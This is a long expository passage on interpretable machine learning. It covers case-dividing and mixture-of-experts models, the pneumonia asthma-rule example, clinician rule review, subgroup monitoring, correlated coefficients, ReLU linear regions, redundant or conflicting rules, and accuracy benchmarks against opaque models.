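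The same page explains any single forecast. Suppose the gates send an hour to the working-hours expert when current power is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Power then contributes $0.61 \times 1.5 = 0.92$ to the forecast, and the other features' contributions are calculated the same way. The model already calculates these contributions, so printing them takes no extra runs, whereas Kernel SHAP would need about 208,000 with the settings from the earlier example. Unlike a list of attributions, the path through the gates also shows when these reasons stop applying.

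The size of the training data also matters for reading the model. The 3,500 hours amount to about 21 weeks, so if the days of the week are equally common, the Monday expert learned from at most 500 hours, spread over some 21 Mondays. A building manager could reasonably ask whether those Mondays included a public holiday or a heatwave.

### The asthma rule

The best-known error that people have found by reading a model concerns pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient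 who died than to a random patient who survived.)

The project was also testing a method that learned if-then rules, and one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the abstract of Caruana's later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about the rule, and they thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home.

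The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they had no way of finding out what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received faster care and therefore looked safer than they were. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same rule about asthma, but as a weight that anyone could see and change.

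Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with an additive model. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few two-way tables for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death. This model doesn't divide patients into cases, but people can read and edit it in much the same way. Its 56 terms included the asthma effect and two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation.

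The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem, a gap in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, as they did for 91% of patients. At a hospital that recorded a normal rate as 80, the model would therefore be making predictions in a range where it had no data.

An expert can easily correct a term by setting it to zero or redrawing it, and because each term averages zero over the training data, deleting one doesn't shift the average risk score. Choosing the right correction is harder. Most asthma patients in the data got intensive treatment, so the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for those who stay at home. Other terms may also carry part of the pattern. For example, the dataset includes wheezing, and if its curve reflected some of the benefit of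 intensive care, deleting the asthma term wouldn't remove that effect.

Correcting how a case-dividing model uses a feature can take more work because each expert has its own coefficient for that feature. Removing one feature from the office forecaster, for example, could mean editing six formulas. If a gate tests the feature, someone also has to decide which expert should receive the inputs that the gate previously separated.

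A model with thousands of terms is impractical to read term by term, but its individual predictions can still be explained. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 mattered. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

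### Checking rules before use

The asthma rule was found by chance. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) checked their model's rules systematically. The model predicts when doctors can take a child off a ventilator, using 46 rules that each describe a subgroup of patients. They asked 25 clinicians whether each subgroup had a better or worse chance of success than patients overall. The median clinician finished in 20 minutes, or less than 30 seconds per rule.

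The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. They disagreed most about a subgroup that the model ranked worst of the 46 and the clinicians ranked 43rd, counting from the worst. In the training data, nobody in this subgroup had come off the ventilator successfully within the prediction window, but in later data from the same hospital about 20% had, and at a second hospital about 40%. Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC at the first hospital from 0.817 to 0.814, which is within the margin of error, and raised it at the second from 0.791 to 0.799.

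Digitale and colleagues describe the gain as small and unlikely to matter clinically. They had no separate dataset for choosing how many rules to drop, so three is just the number that scored best in the tests. They also think the clinicians may have been wrong about the most disputed rule. The patients it covered had typically been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians may have taken this as a sign that a child was nearly ready to come off, when it meant only that the child was still on one. The study does show that such a review takes little effort. The review had only a slight effect on predictions, but this was a model in which it found no major faults.

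Experts can also edit a readable model directly. *IDEA* (2026) presents a system that turns a language model's judgments into a formula with named factors and adjustable weights. Experts looked at 100 of its wrong predictions and deleted factors they thought irrelevant or added missing ones. This corrected 38 of the predictions. Giving equivalent advice in words to a language model that reasons step by step corrected 12. Because the sample contained only errors, the experiment can't show how many correct predictions the same edits would have made wrong.

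### Monitoring each case separately

An operator can also use the division into cases to plan how to monitor the model before it makes its first forecast. Suppose Mondays are a seventh of all hours and the office forecaster is equally accurate in every case. If its average error on Mondays doubles, its overall error rises by only 14%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. An operator who tracks the error in each case would see the doubling.

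*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that uneven decline of this kind is common. In its example, a model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, and this small difference could hide serious harm to one subgroup. Its method tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. It then separates changes in who the patients are from changes in how their features relate to the outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also proposes a test that can detect trouble in one region of the inputs while overall performance stays stable, and lists gradual drift as an open problem.

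An operator of a case-dividing model can roughly perform both checks by counting the inputs that reach each expert and recording each expert's errors. But the affected group may not match any of the model's cases. If a new tenant moves into one floor of the office, forecasts could get slightly worse in all six cases. Singh and colleagues search for the affected subgroup without assuming its boundaries, so their method could find groups that a case-by-case count would miss.

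### Fraud monitoring at banks

NEC's main example of readable rules in use is fraud monitoring, and the evidence comes from NEC and one of its customers. Sugiyama's article for NEC explains that banks already have systems that raise an alert when, for example, a payment or the number of deposits exceeds a limit. If a bank sets the limits low enough to miss nothing, its staff must check many false alarms. Heterogeneous Mixture Learning learns from the staff's past decisions and dismisses alerts that resemble earlier false alarms, so staff check only the alerts it can't resolve. For suspicious alerts, it gives staff reasons to include in their reports to the authorities. Sugiyama writes that several financial institutions use the service.

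Sugiyama doesn't discuss two consequences of this design. First, the model learns to predict staff decisions, which are sometimes wrong about who was laundering money. If reviewers habitually cleared a certain kind of customer without enough scrutiny, a rule for dismissing those alerts would look accurate, but someone reading the rules could notice the habit. Second, the rules that dismiss alerts need the closest reading before use, because staff may never look at those alerts again.

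The only performance figure comes from SBI Securities and NEC's joint announcement, *SBI 証券、NEC と共同で、国内で初めてインサイダー取引の審査業務に AI を導入* (2021). In a trial that began in the 2020 financial year, the same technique scored trades for signs of insider dealing and gave reasons for its scores. The companies reported that it cut first-stage review time by about 90%, but they gave no figures for missed cases or false alarms. We also cannot tell how much of the saving came from the reasons, since an equally accurate score without reasons might have saved as much time.

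NEC (2023) later announced that it would build a shared system for scoring money-laundering alerts at Japanese banks. The announcement lists unexplainable "black box" judgments among the risks to control, but it doesn't name the technique, so we don't count it as another use of Heterogeneous Mixture Learning. None of these sources describes an error that bank staff found by reading a rule.

### Coefficients on correlated inputs

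The office forecaster's Monday expert has coefficients of 1.46, −1.13 and 0.65 on three successive power readings. In the formula, a higher first or third reading raises the forecast and a higher second reading lowers it, but it would be strange for a building to behave this way.

A coefficient describes what happens when one input changes and the others don't, and successive power readings hardly ever behave like that. If all three are one standard deviation higher, the forecast rises by $1.46 - 1.13 + 0.65 = 0.98$. The three terms can also be rearranged. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the readings in order,

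$$1.46a - 1.13b + 0.65c = 0.98b + 1.46(a - b) + 0.65(c - b)$$

A reader of the right-hand side would conclude that the forecast follows the middle reading and is higher when the readings on either side exceed it. Both sides of the equation give the same forecast for every hour, but the middle reading has a negative coefficient on one side and a positive one on the other.

Correlated inputs can produce such signs even when one of them has nothing to do with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest example. Let $s$ be the quantity we want to predict and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and suppose we can measure only $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The perfect formula is

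$$\hat{s} = x_1 - x_2$$

The two coefficients are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. The model uses $x_2$ only to remove the disturbance from $x_1$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still need age to determine whether a reading is high for the patient's age.

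We can't tell from the three coefficients whether the building really behaves differently on Mondays when power use is changing, for instance as equipment starts up after the weekend. Their signs may be partly noise. If two readings have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times the standard error of their sum, so the data can determine the combined effect well even when they determine the separate effects badly. Refitting the expert on other Mondays would help to check, because a real pattern should give similar coefficients again.

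A cheaper safeguard is to print a second number beside each coefficient. Haufe and colleagues recommend relating the model's output to each input separately, which gives $x_2$ a score of zero in the example above. For the Monday expert, suppose that neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95 and the outer two 0.90. We then calculate:

| Power reading | Coefficient | Typical combined contribution of all three when this one is one standard deviation above average |
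|---|---|---|
| First | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Second | −1.13 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The negative sign is gone, and the three readings look almost interchangeable. Digitale and colleagues did something similar in their survey, comparing the clinicians' answers with the actual success rate in each subgroup rather than with the coefficient the model had given the rule.

Haufe and colleagues list the post-hoc methods LIME, SHAP and permutation importance among those that assign importance to suppressors, and they argue that linear models, additive models and other supposedly readable types share the weakness. Additive models like the one for pneumonia are also non-identifiable, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), which means that different sets of terms can give the same predictions. If two features always have the same value, for example, a model can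 assign the whole effect to either one or split it between them, and the data can't show which is right. The paper urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

This makes it riskier to correct a model by hand. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected attribute such as sex, and an auditor sees its large coefficient and sets it to zero. The formula becomes $\hat{s} = x_1 = s + d$. The output now depends on $d$, which it didn't before, so the auditor has introduced the influence that the edit was meant to remove. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring. A non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model uses the attribute or that it is cancelling the attribute's effect on other inputs, and finding out which requires knowing how the data arose.

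### What the model does and what causes demand

Even a stable coefficient with a sensible sign needn't describe a cause. The coefficient of 0.61 on current power in working hours means that the model forecasts higher demand when the meter reads higher. The reading is useful because much of what is running in the building now will still be running later. If the manager installs a battery that supplies part of the building and the meter reads one standard deviation lower, the forecast falls by 0.61, but the people and machines in the building need as much energy as before. Switching off equipment for the rest of the day would lower both the reading and later demand, but the model would respond to the lower reading in the same way.

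*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a model that fits a linear formula for each prediction, and warns that practitioners may take the coefficients as causal evidence. Caruana and colleagues were tempted to read their own curves causally. The predicted risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at about age 67, and they wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance was responsible, but they couldn't rule out overfitting or a correlation with some other variable. They also note that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the other curves.

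The asthma rule accurately described the model and the hospital records. It was wrong only as a guide to what would happen if hospitals stopped admitting these patients. The rule itself did not show this, and the doctors could explain it because they knew how hospitals treated people with asthma.

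## When does a model divided into cases stop being readable?

The office forecaster fits on a page because each gate tests one feature, there are only six experts, and every hour follows a single path to one of them. Many other models that divide their inputs into cases lack at least one of these properties. Their rules may be easy to print, but a reader can still be wrong about which rule applies, or about whether any single rule produced the output.

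### A switch that nobody can read

In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of gate on the same task, forecasting sales at shops in the Rossmann chain from 30 features. Their 20 experts are either linear formulas or small soft decision trees, whose tests send each input down both branches, with a weight on each. A linear gate computes a weighted sum for each expert and picks the expert with the highest sum. A neural gate uses a neural network to pick the expert. Some versions also have a fallback, a large neural network that handles inputs the readable experts can't predict well.

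| Gate | Experts | Inputs that reach a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One linear formula | 100% | 1,499 |
| Linear | Linear | 100% | 1,299 |
| Linear | Soft trees | 100% | 821 |
| Neural | Linear | 100% | 671 |
| Neural | Soft trees | 100% | 548 |
| Linear, with fallback | Linear | 18% | 453 |
| Linear, with fallback | Soft trees | 40% | 487 |
| Neural, with fallback | Soft trees | 43% | 452 |
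| None | One neural network | 0% | 458 |

Replacing the linear gate with a neural one roughly halves the error, even though the experts are still linear formulas. Much of the model's accuracy therefore depends on the neural gate, which nobody can read.

Ismail and colleagues report that soft trees can handle about 40% of inputs with almost no loss of accuracy, but the version that matches the plain neural network uses neural gates. With linear gates, the error is 6% higher than the plain network's, and the share of inputs that linear experts can handle at equal accuracy is 18%. An opaque network makes the forecasts for all the other inputs, and if the gate is neural too, nobody can tell in advance which inputs those will be.

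A linear gate can also be hard to read. If it uses the 30 features and the recent errors of all 20 experts, it has 1,000 weights, while the linear experts have 600 in total.

With two experts a linear gate is manageable. Ismail and colleagues print a complete model of this kind for electricity use. If we subtract one expert's score from the other's, expert 1 applies when

$$-0.02x_{t-1} - 0.08x_{t-2} + 0.82x_{t-3} + 0.15e_1 - 0.11e_2 > 0$$

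where the $x$ terms are earlier readings and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the experts' recent errors. The reading $x_{t-3}$ decides almost by itself. A reader can also spot something odd, which is that a larger recent error by expert 1 makes the gate more likely to choose expert 1. This may mean very little, because the experts are nearly identical (if all three readings are 1, they forecast 0.831 and 0.819), so their errors will usually rise and fall together. It is the same problem as the Monday expert's coefficients on successive power readings, but here it affects the switch.

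Ismail and colleagues also ran a user study, with 15 participants and 77 answers. Participants saw an explanation and predicted whether a change to the input would raise the sales forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. They were right 69% of the time with the formula from the chosen expert and 42% with SHAP values for a neural network. The study did not test how well people read the gate, and the two explanations described different models.

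In *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) adapted the neural gating of mixture-of-experts language models to groups of features that people define in advance. To predict whether students will pass an online course, for example, they sorted 45 measures of student activity into groups such as effort, regularity and proactivity. A neural gate activates a few groups for each student, and a separate expert, which can be a neural network, processes each active group.

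Swamy and colleagues write that a prediction from such a model can be attributed to the active groups alone. We think this claim is too strong because, although the experts for the inactive groups contribute nothing, the gate uses all the features to decide which groups to activate. A student's regularity could therefore change the prediction by switching the effort group on or off, even when the regularity group is inactive. Swamy and colleagues do state that they aim to explain individual decisions, not the whole model.

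### A readable rulebook with an opaque selector

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) kept the neural switch but made every rule it can choose readable. One neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into yes-or-no concepts, such as "red" and "round". A second network selects a rule from a stored rulebook. Each rule lists concepts that must be present or absent, and the output is "yes" if the input meets all of the selected rule's conditions.

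Suppose a lender's rulebook has two rules, and the selector picks one of them for each applicant:

- approve if income is high and debt is low
- approve if income is high and employment is long.

Income, debt and employment have eight possible combinations. Both rules refuse the applicant in five of them and approve in one, so the selector affects the outcome only in the remaining two. For example, an applicant with high income, low debt and short employment gets a loan under one rule but not the other.

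The rulebook therefore settles some outcomes before anyone applies, and a computer can check such guarantees automatically. Debot and colleagues verified that a model that classifies celebrity photographs never predicts wavy hair for someone it has classified as bald, because every rule that can predict wavy hair requires "not bald".

How far the rulebook determines the model's predictions depends on the rules. Debot and colleagues proved that three trivial rules are enough to reproduce any yes-or-no classifier: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". For any combination of concepts, at least one of these rules gives yes and at least one gives no, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing the rule. Someone could read all three rules and still learn nothing about how the model classifies its inputs.

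Their remedy is to reward rules that resemble the inputs they apply to. During training, each concept multiplies the selected rule's score by 1 if the rule matches the input on that concept, 0.5 if the rule doesn't use it and 0 if the rule contradicts it. With ten concepts, a perfectly matching rule scores 1 and "always yes" scores about 0.001. But this reward applies only to examples whose correct answer is "yes". The selector can still refuse the applicant with low debt and short employment by choosing the employment rule, and refusals are the decisions a lender most needs to explain.

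An experiment by Debot and colleagues shows how much information can pass through the selector. The task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. When they removed the concepts for 0 and 1, the accuracy of a neural network that used only the concepts fell from 97% to 73%, while their own model's accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. They present this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but the missing information must have reached the output through the selector, which nobody can read. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the approach to concepts that depend on other concepts, and keeps the neural selector.

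These designs differ in what people can learn and when:

| Model | Readable when training ends | Known once an input arrives | Never readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB/HME | Every gate and every formula | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Mixture with a linear gate | Every gate score and every linear expert | Nothing more | Nothing, if the model is small |
| Mixture with a neural gate | Every linear expert | Which expert applies | Why it applies |
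| Mixture with a neural gate and a fallback | The readable experts | Whether a readable expert applies, and which | The gate and the fallback network |
| InterpretCC | The groups of features | Which groups are active, and their weights | The gate, and any neural experts |
| Concept-based memory reasoning | Every rule, and whatever holds under all of them | The concepts, and the weight of each rule | How the networks find concepts and choose rules |

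The best remedy is a gate that tests one feature at a time, if it is accurate enough. This kind of gate is worth trying first because linear gates did about as well as neural ones in Ismail and colleagues' time-series forecasts. If the task needs a neural gate, developers should promise only what is true under every rule the gate can select.

### Too many cases

Some models are unreadable because they have so many cases, even though their switch and experts are both known exactly. The most important example is the ReLU network, a very common type of neural network. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the whole network is a linear formula as long as no neuron changes state.

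Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, wrote out this formula. Let $W^{(l)}$ be the weights between one layer and the next, and let $D^{(l)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With $L$ hidden layers, the coefficients are

$$\tilde w = W^{(L)} D^{(L)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(0)}$$

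A similar expression gives the constant. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the result to convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. A ReLU network is thus a case-dividing model with a hard switch (the pattern of neurons that are on) and a linear expert for each pattern.

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, two neurons in the first layer and four in the second. The first layer computes $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, which divides the plane into quarters according to which first-layer neurons are on. In the quarter where both are on, the four second-layer neurons each add a straight boundary, dividing it into 11 pieces. The two quarters with one neuron on have five pieces each. The quarter where both are off is a single piece because the output there is constant. In total, the six neurons produce 22 linear pieces.

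Suppose the output is the sum of the four second-layer neurons. With Sudjianto and colleagues' weights, all six neurons are on around $(0, 1)$, and the formula there is $2.95x_2 - 1.2$. Around $(1, 0)$ three of them are off, and the formula becomes $1.06x_1 + 1.06x_2 - 0.6$. So $x_1$ has no effect in the first piece but matters as much as $x_2$ in the second.

Twenty-two formulas would be tedious to read but possible. The number grows very quickly, however. A single layer of $k$ neurons with $d$ inputs can create up to

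$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{k}{j}$$

pieces, which gives the 11 above for $k = 4$ and $d = 2$. For 100 neurons and the office forecaster's 14 features, it is about $5 \times 10^{16}$. With $L$ layers, the number can grow as fast as $k^{dL}$.

These are upper limits, and trained networks have fewer pieces, but counting them is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that exact counting is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most of the six definitions of a piece in current use.

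A reader could look only at pieces that contain training data. The office's 3,500 hours can fall into at most 3,500 pieces. But Sudjianto and colleagues found that large networks often have pieces with a single training example, or with examples of only one class. The network has an exact formula for such a piece, but one example is very little evidence for its coefficients. To fix this, they merge neighbouring pieces with similar coefficients and absorb the nearly empty ones into larger neighbours. This produces a new, simpler model, so its accuracy needs testing again.

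Trees and rule sets can also grow too large. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, note that accurate ones may have hundreds of nodes or rules, and propose a shorter description that people use for reading while the original continues to make the predictions. It merges rules with similar outputs and tolerates some exceptions. In their example, the rules give the length of a walk:

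- up to 5 km/h of wind: 35 to 40 minutes
- 5 to 10 km/h: 30 to 35 minutes
- 8 to 10 km/h: 25 to 30 minutes.

Merging the first two rules gives "up to 10 km/h: 30 to 40 minutes", which contradicts the third rule. Adilova and colleagues score a merged rule by the share of the rules it covers that agree with it. The user sets the lowest acceptable score.

This is a post-hoc explanation of a readable model, and its fidelity is limited in the same way as a surrogate's. We prefer to limit the number of cases during training, as FAB/HME does with its penalties, because people then read the same rules the model uses to predict. Merging is still useful for a large model that is already in use.

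### Conditions that make no difference

A short tree can also mislead, because its paths often contain conditions that have no effect on the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post:

- long: skips
- short, new thread: reads
- short, follow-up, known author: reads
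- short, follow-up, unknown author: skips.

In the third path, it doesn't matter whether the post is a follow-up, because the person reads every short post by a known author, but someone reading the path would think it does. In the fourth path, the length is redundant, since the person skips long posts anyway. The tree needs these tests to sort other posts, and a path records every test along the way, whether or not it affects the answer.

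Some rules can't be represented by a decision tree without unnecessary conditions. Suppose a bank raises an alert whenever a transaction shows at least one of 20 warning signs. Any tree that represents this rule exactly has a path where the first 19 signs checked are absent and the 20th is present. The path has 20 conditions, but the last one alone is enough to raise the alert. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of signs.

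They also measured redundancy in trees trained on a wide range of public datasets. On average, 32% of paths had at least one redundant condition with one training program, and 47% with another. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a redundant path even in a textbook tree with only two tests. Searching for the best tree doesn't solve the problem, because the search minimises errors and tree size, not the length of each reason. In four published trees from methods that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions, though two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

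To remove unneeded conditions from a path, a program drops them one at a time and puts a condition back only if the remaining ones no longer exclude every path with a different answer. For one of the two training programs, this took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. That seems too strong to us, because their own method easily removes the redundant conditions from a path. A path with redundant conditions is also still a correct sufficient reason. The danger is that someone will act on a condition that makes no difference. For example, a refused applicant might spend a year changing it.

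This type of redundancy occurs mainly in trees with a fixed answer in each leaf. In a model like the office forecaster, where each leaf has its own formula, dropping a condition usually lets in inputs that need a different formula, so the condition has to stay.

### Rules that contradict each other

In a tree, each input follows exactly one path. A rule set doesn't have to share tests between its rules, so it can be shorter, but several rules may then apply to one input. In the walking example, a wind of 9 km/h meets the conditions of two rules, one for 30 to 35 minutes and one for 25 to 30 minutes. The model's answer depends on how it resolves this conflict, so neither rule is enough to determine it.

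*Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) describes how common ways of resolving conflicts between rules introduce a hidden order. One method follows the matching rule with the best F1-score (a measure that combines two kinds of error), and another follows the most accurate one. Suppose a model has the rule "if fever, then flu" and a higher-ranked rule "if blood in stool, then dysentery". If it diagnoses a patient with flu, the fever is only part of the reason, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient having no blood in the stool. With many higher-ranked rules, a complete reason would have to exclude all of them. Rule lists have the same problem, but their order is visible.

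Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give a way to find such conflicts before anyone uses the model. For each pair of rules with different outputs, a logic solver checks whether any possible input meets the conditions of both. Two of their example rules are:

- salary above 0 and weight above 90: class 1
- size above 120 and weight below 85: class 0.

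These rules can't conflict, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85. If the first rule instead required a salary and a size of exactly 140, someone with a salary, a size of 140 and a weight of 80 would meet both rules. The check for conflicts can include background facts, such as that only adults have salaries, so that it excludes people who couldn't exist.

When a model's rules don't conflict, a person can explain a prediction by pointing to a rule that the input matches. Siala and colleagues found that widely used programs learn rule sets with conflicts or redundant conditions. They also found conflicts between rules produced by Anchors, so two of its rules for the same model can support opposite predictions for one input.

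Yang's method lets rules overlap only if they give similar probabilities. Suppose two rules each cover 100 patients, with few patients in common, and 90% of patients under one rule have the illness, compared with 10% under the other. For patients covered by both, the method uses the rate in the two groups combined, which is about 50%. That rate fits badly whenever either rule alone would have been right, so training avoids such overlaps. If the rates were 90% and 88%, combining them would change almost nothing.

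To test whether order still mattered, Yang let the model pick one of the matching rules at random. This changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on all 31 datasets. For CN2, an older method that averages the matching rules, random picking usually changed the AUC by more than 0.01, and by more than 0.05 on eight datasets. The new method also had the best AUC on 11 of the 31 datasets, so it remained competitive without the hidden order.

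### Outputs that no single rule produced

CN2's averaging has the same drawback as a soft gate, because nobody can trace a blended output to a single rule or expert. Suppose two experts forecast $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the gate gives expert 2 a weight of $\pi_2$. Attributing the output to expert 1 alone then leaves an error of $\pi_2(f_2 - f_1)$. This error is small if the gate gives expert 1 nearly all the weight or if the experts nearly agree. A developer could print it beside each output.

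Reporting both formulas and their weights still doesn't show what would happen if an input changed, because the weights can change too. Suppose one expert always forecasts 0 and the other always forecasts 10, and the gate gives the second a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the temperature. At $x = 0$, the forecast rises by 2.5 per unit of temperature, entirely because of the gate, since neither expert uses temperature.

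Designs with neural switches blend cases in different ways. InterpretCC drops the inactive groups when it makes a prediction but adds up the weighted outputs of the active ones, so a complete explanation has to list each active group's share. Debot and colleagues average the answers of all their rules, weighted by the selector. Their guarantees still hold if the concepts are definite, because an average of refusals is still a refusal. But an explanation that names one rule may not hold, because the other rules could have supplied 40% of the weight. FURIA, a method that Yang discusses, lets rules apply by degrees and combines them all, so no single rule is the reason for an output.

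Ismail and colleagues blend the experts' outputs during training and then use only the most probable expert, so each expert has to be accurate by itself. If training measured only the blended output's error, two experts that forecast $-2$ and 2 for a true value of 0 would have no error at equal weights, but either one alone would be wrong by 2. Their training objective would penalise both of these experts because it compares each expert with the true value separately, as does the likelihood that EM maximises. They then freeze the experts and train the gate further, but the objective still includes every expert in proportion to its weight. FAB/HME goes further by adjusting the model after its gates have become hard, which seems to us the better remedy when people will read the result.

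Hard gates make the output jump at the boundary. In the temperature example, a hard gate at $x = 0$ makes the forecast jump from 0 to 10, so a small thermometer error near 0 could switch the forecast from one value to the other. Since the threshold is readable, an operator can flag inputs close to it and show the forecasts from both sides.

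## How much accuracy does a readable division cost?

Single-feature gates, hard boundaries and a small number of cases keep a model readable but limit what it can represent. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, Wang and Lin (2021) argue that some loss is often inevitable, because developers of opaque models pursue accuracy alone, while a readable model must also satisfy its users, some of whom accept only a few rules. They grant that readable models sometimes match opaque ones, but write that opaque models more often outperform them on complicated tasks.

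Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2018 that readable models often lose no accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that simple and complex models tend to perform about equally once analysts have prepared such data well. A readable model also helps analysts find faults in the data, such as the missing heart rates in the pneumonia records, and fixing those faults can make the next model more accurate.

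A readable model can be more accurate than an opaque one on new data, because the limits that make it readable also stop it from memorising noise. On the training data, the best opaque model is always at least as accurate, because it could make the same predictions as the readable one. Seo and Li (2024), in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, predicted the survival of melanoma patients with several models. A neural network had an AUC of 0.986 on the training patients and 0.715 on new ones. Logistic regression had a lower AUC on the training patients, 0.829, but a slightly higher one on new patients, 0.739.

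*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two earlier studies of the trade-off between accuracy and readability. Johansson and colleagues found that readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ensembles on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off in public policy data.

### Recent benchmarks on tables

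*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* has the broadest recent comparison of readable and opaque models, covering 386 classification tests and 119 regression datasets. The table below gives our averages over the classification tests, and it gives regression errors as a fraction of the outputs' standard deviation.

| Model | What a person can read | Classification accuracy | Regression error |
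|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or ridge regression | The whole model | 76.0% | 0.702 |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | The whole model | 81.0% | 0.601 |
| MAPLE | A formula for each prediction | 81.2% | 0.571 |
| CatBoost | Nothing directly | 82.1% | 0.537 |
| TICL³ | A formula for each prediction | 83.4% | 0.515 |
| TabICLv2 | Nothing directly | 84.5% | 0.479 |

An EBM is an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. CatBoost combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes the new dataset's labelled rows as part of its input.

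EBMs are 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost, which is close to what we would expect from Rudin's argument. But they are 3.5 points behind TabICLv2, and their regression error is 25% higher. Opaque models have improved, so evidence that readable models were as accurate as the tree ensembles of 2018 doesn't show that they match the best opaque models now. We are cautious about the exact figures because TICL³'s developers ran the comparison and limited every training set to 1,600 rows. A network pretrained on other tables probably has its largest advantage on small datasets like these.

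TICL³ loses much less accuracy, but it is only locally readable. It starts with one linear formula for the whole dataset. For each prediction, it then finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents as most similar to the input, and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas. Nobody can read why the foundation model represents those rows as similar to the input.

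A variant fits 64 regional formulas in advance and blends the ones nearest to each input. Its average accuracy is 83.2%, and people can inspect the formulas as soon as training ends. But for 44% of the real inputs tested, every coefficient in the blended formula was zero. Those predictions depended only on the formulas' constants and on how the foundation model weighted them, and people can't read how it sets those weights.

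Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, the F1-score averaged over the classes. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed XGBoost, another tree ensemble, by 0.015 on two datasets and by 0.19, the largest gap, on a third. A neural network designed to be readable trailed XGBoost by at most 0.064.

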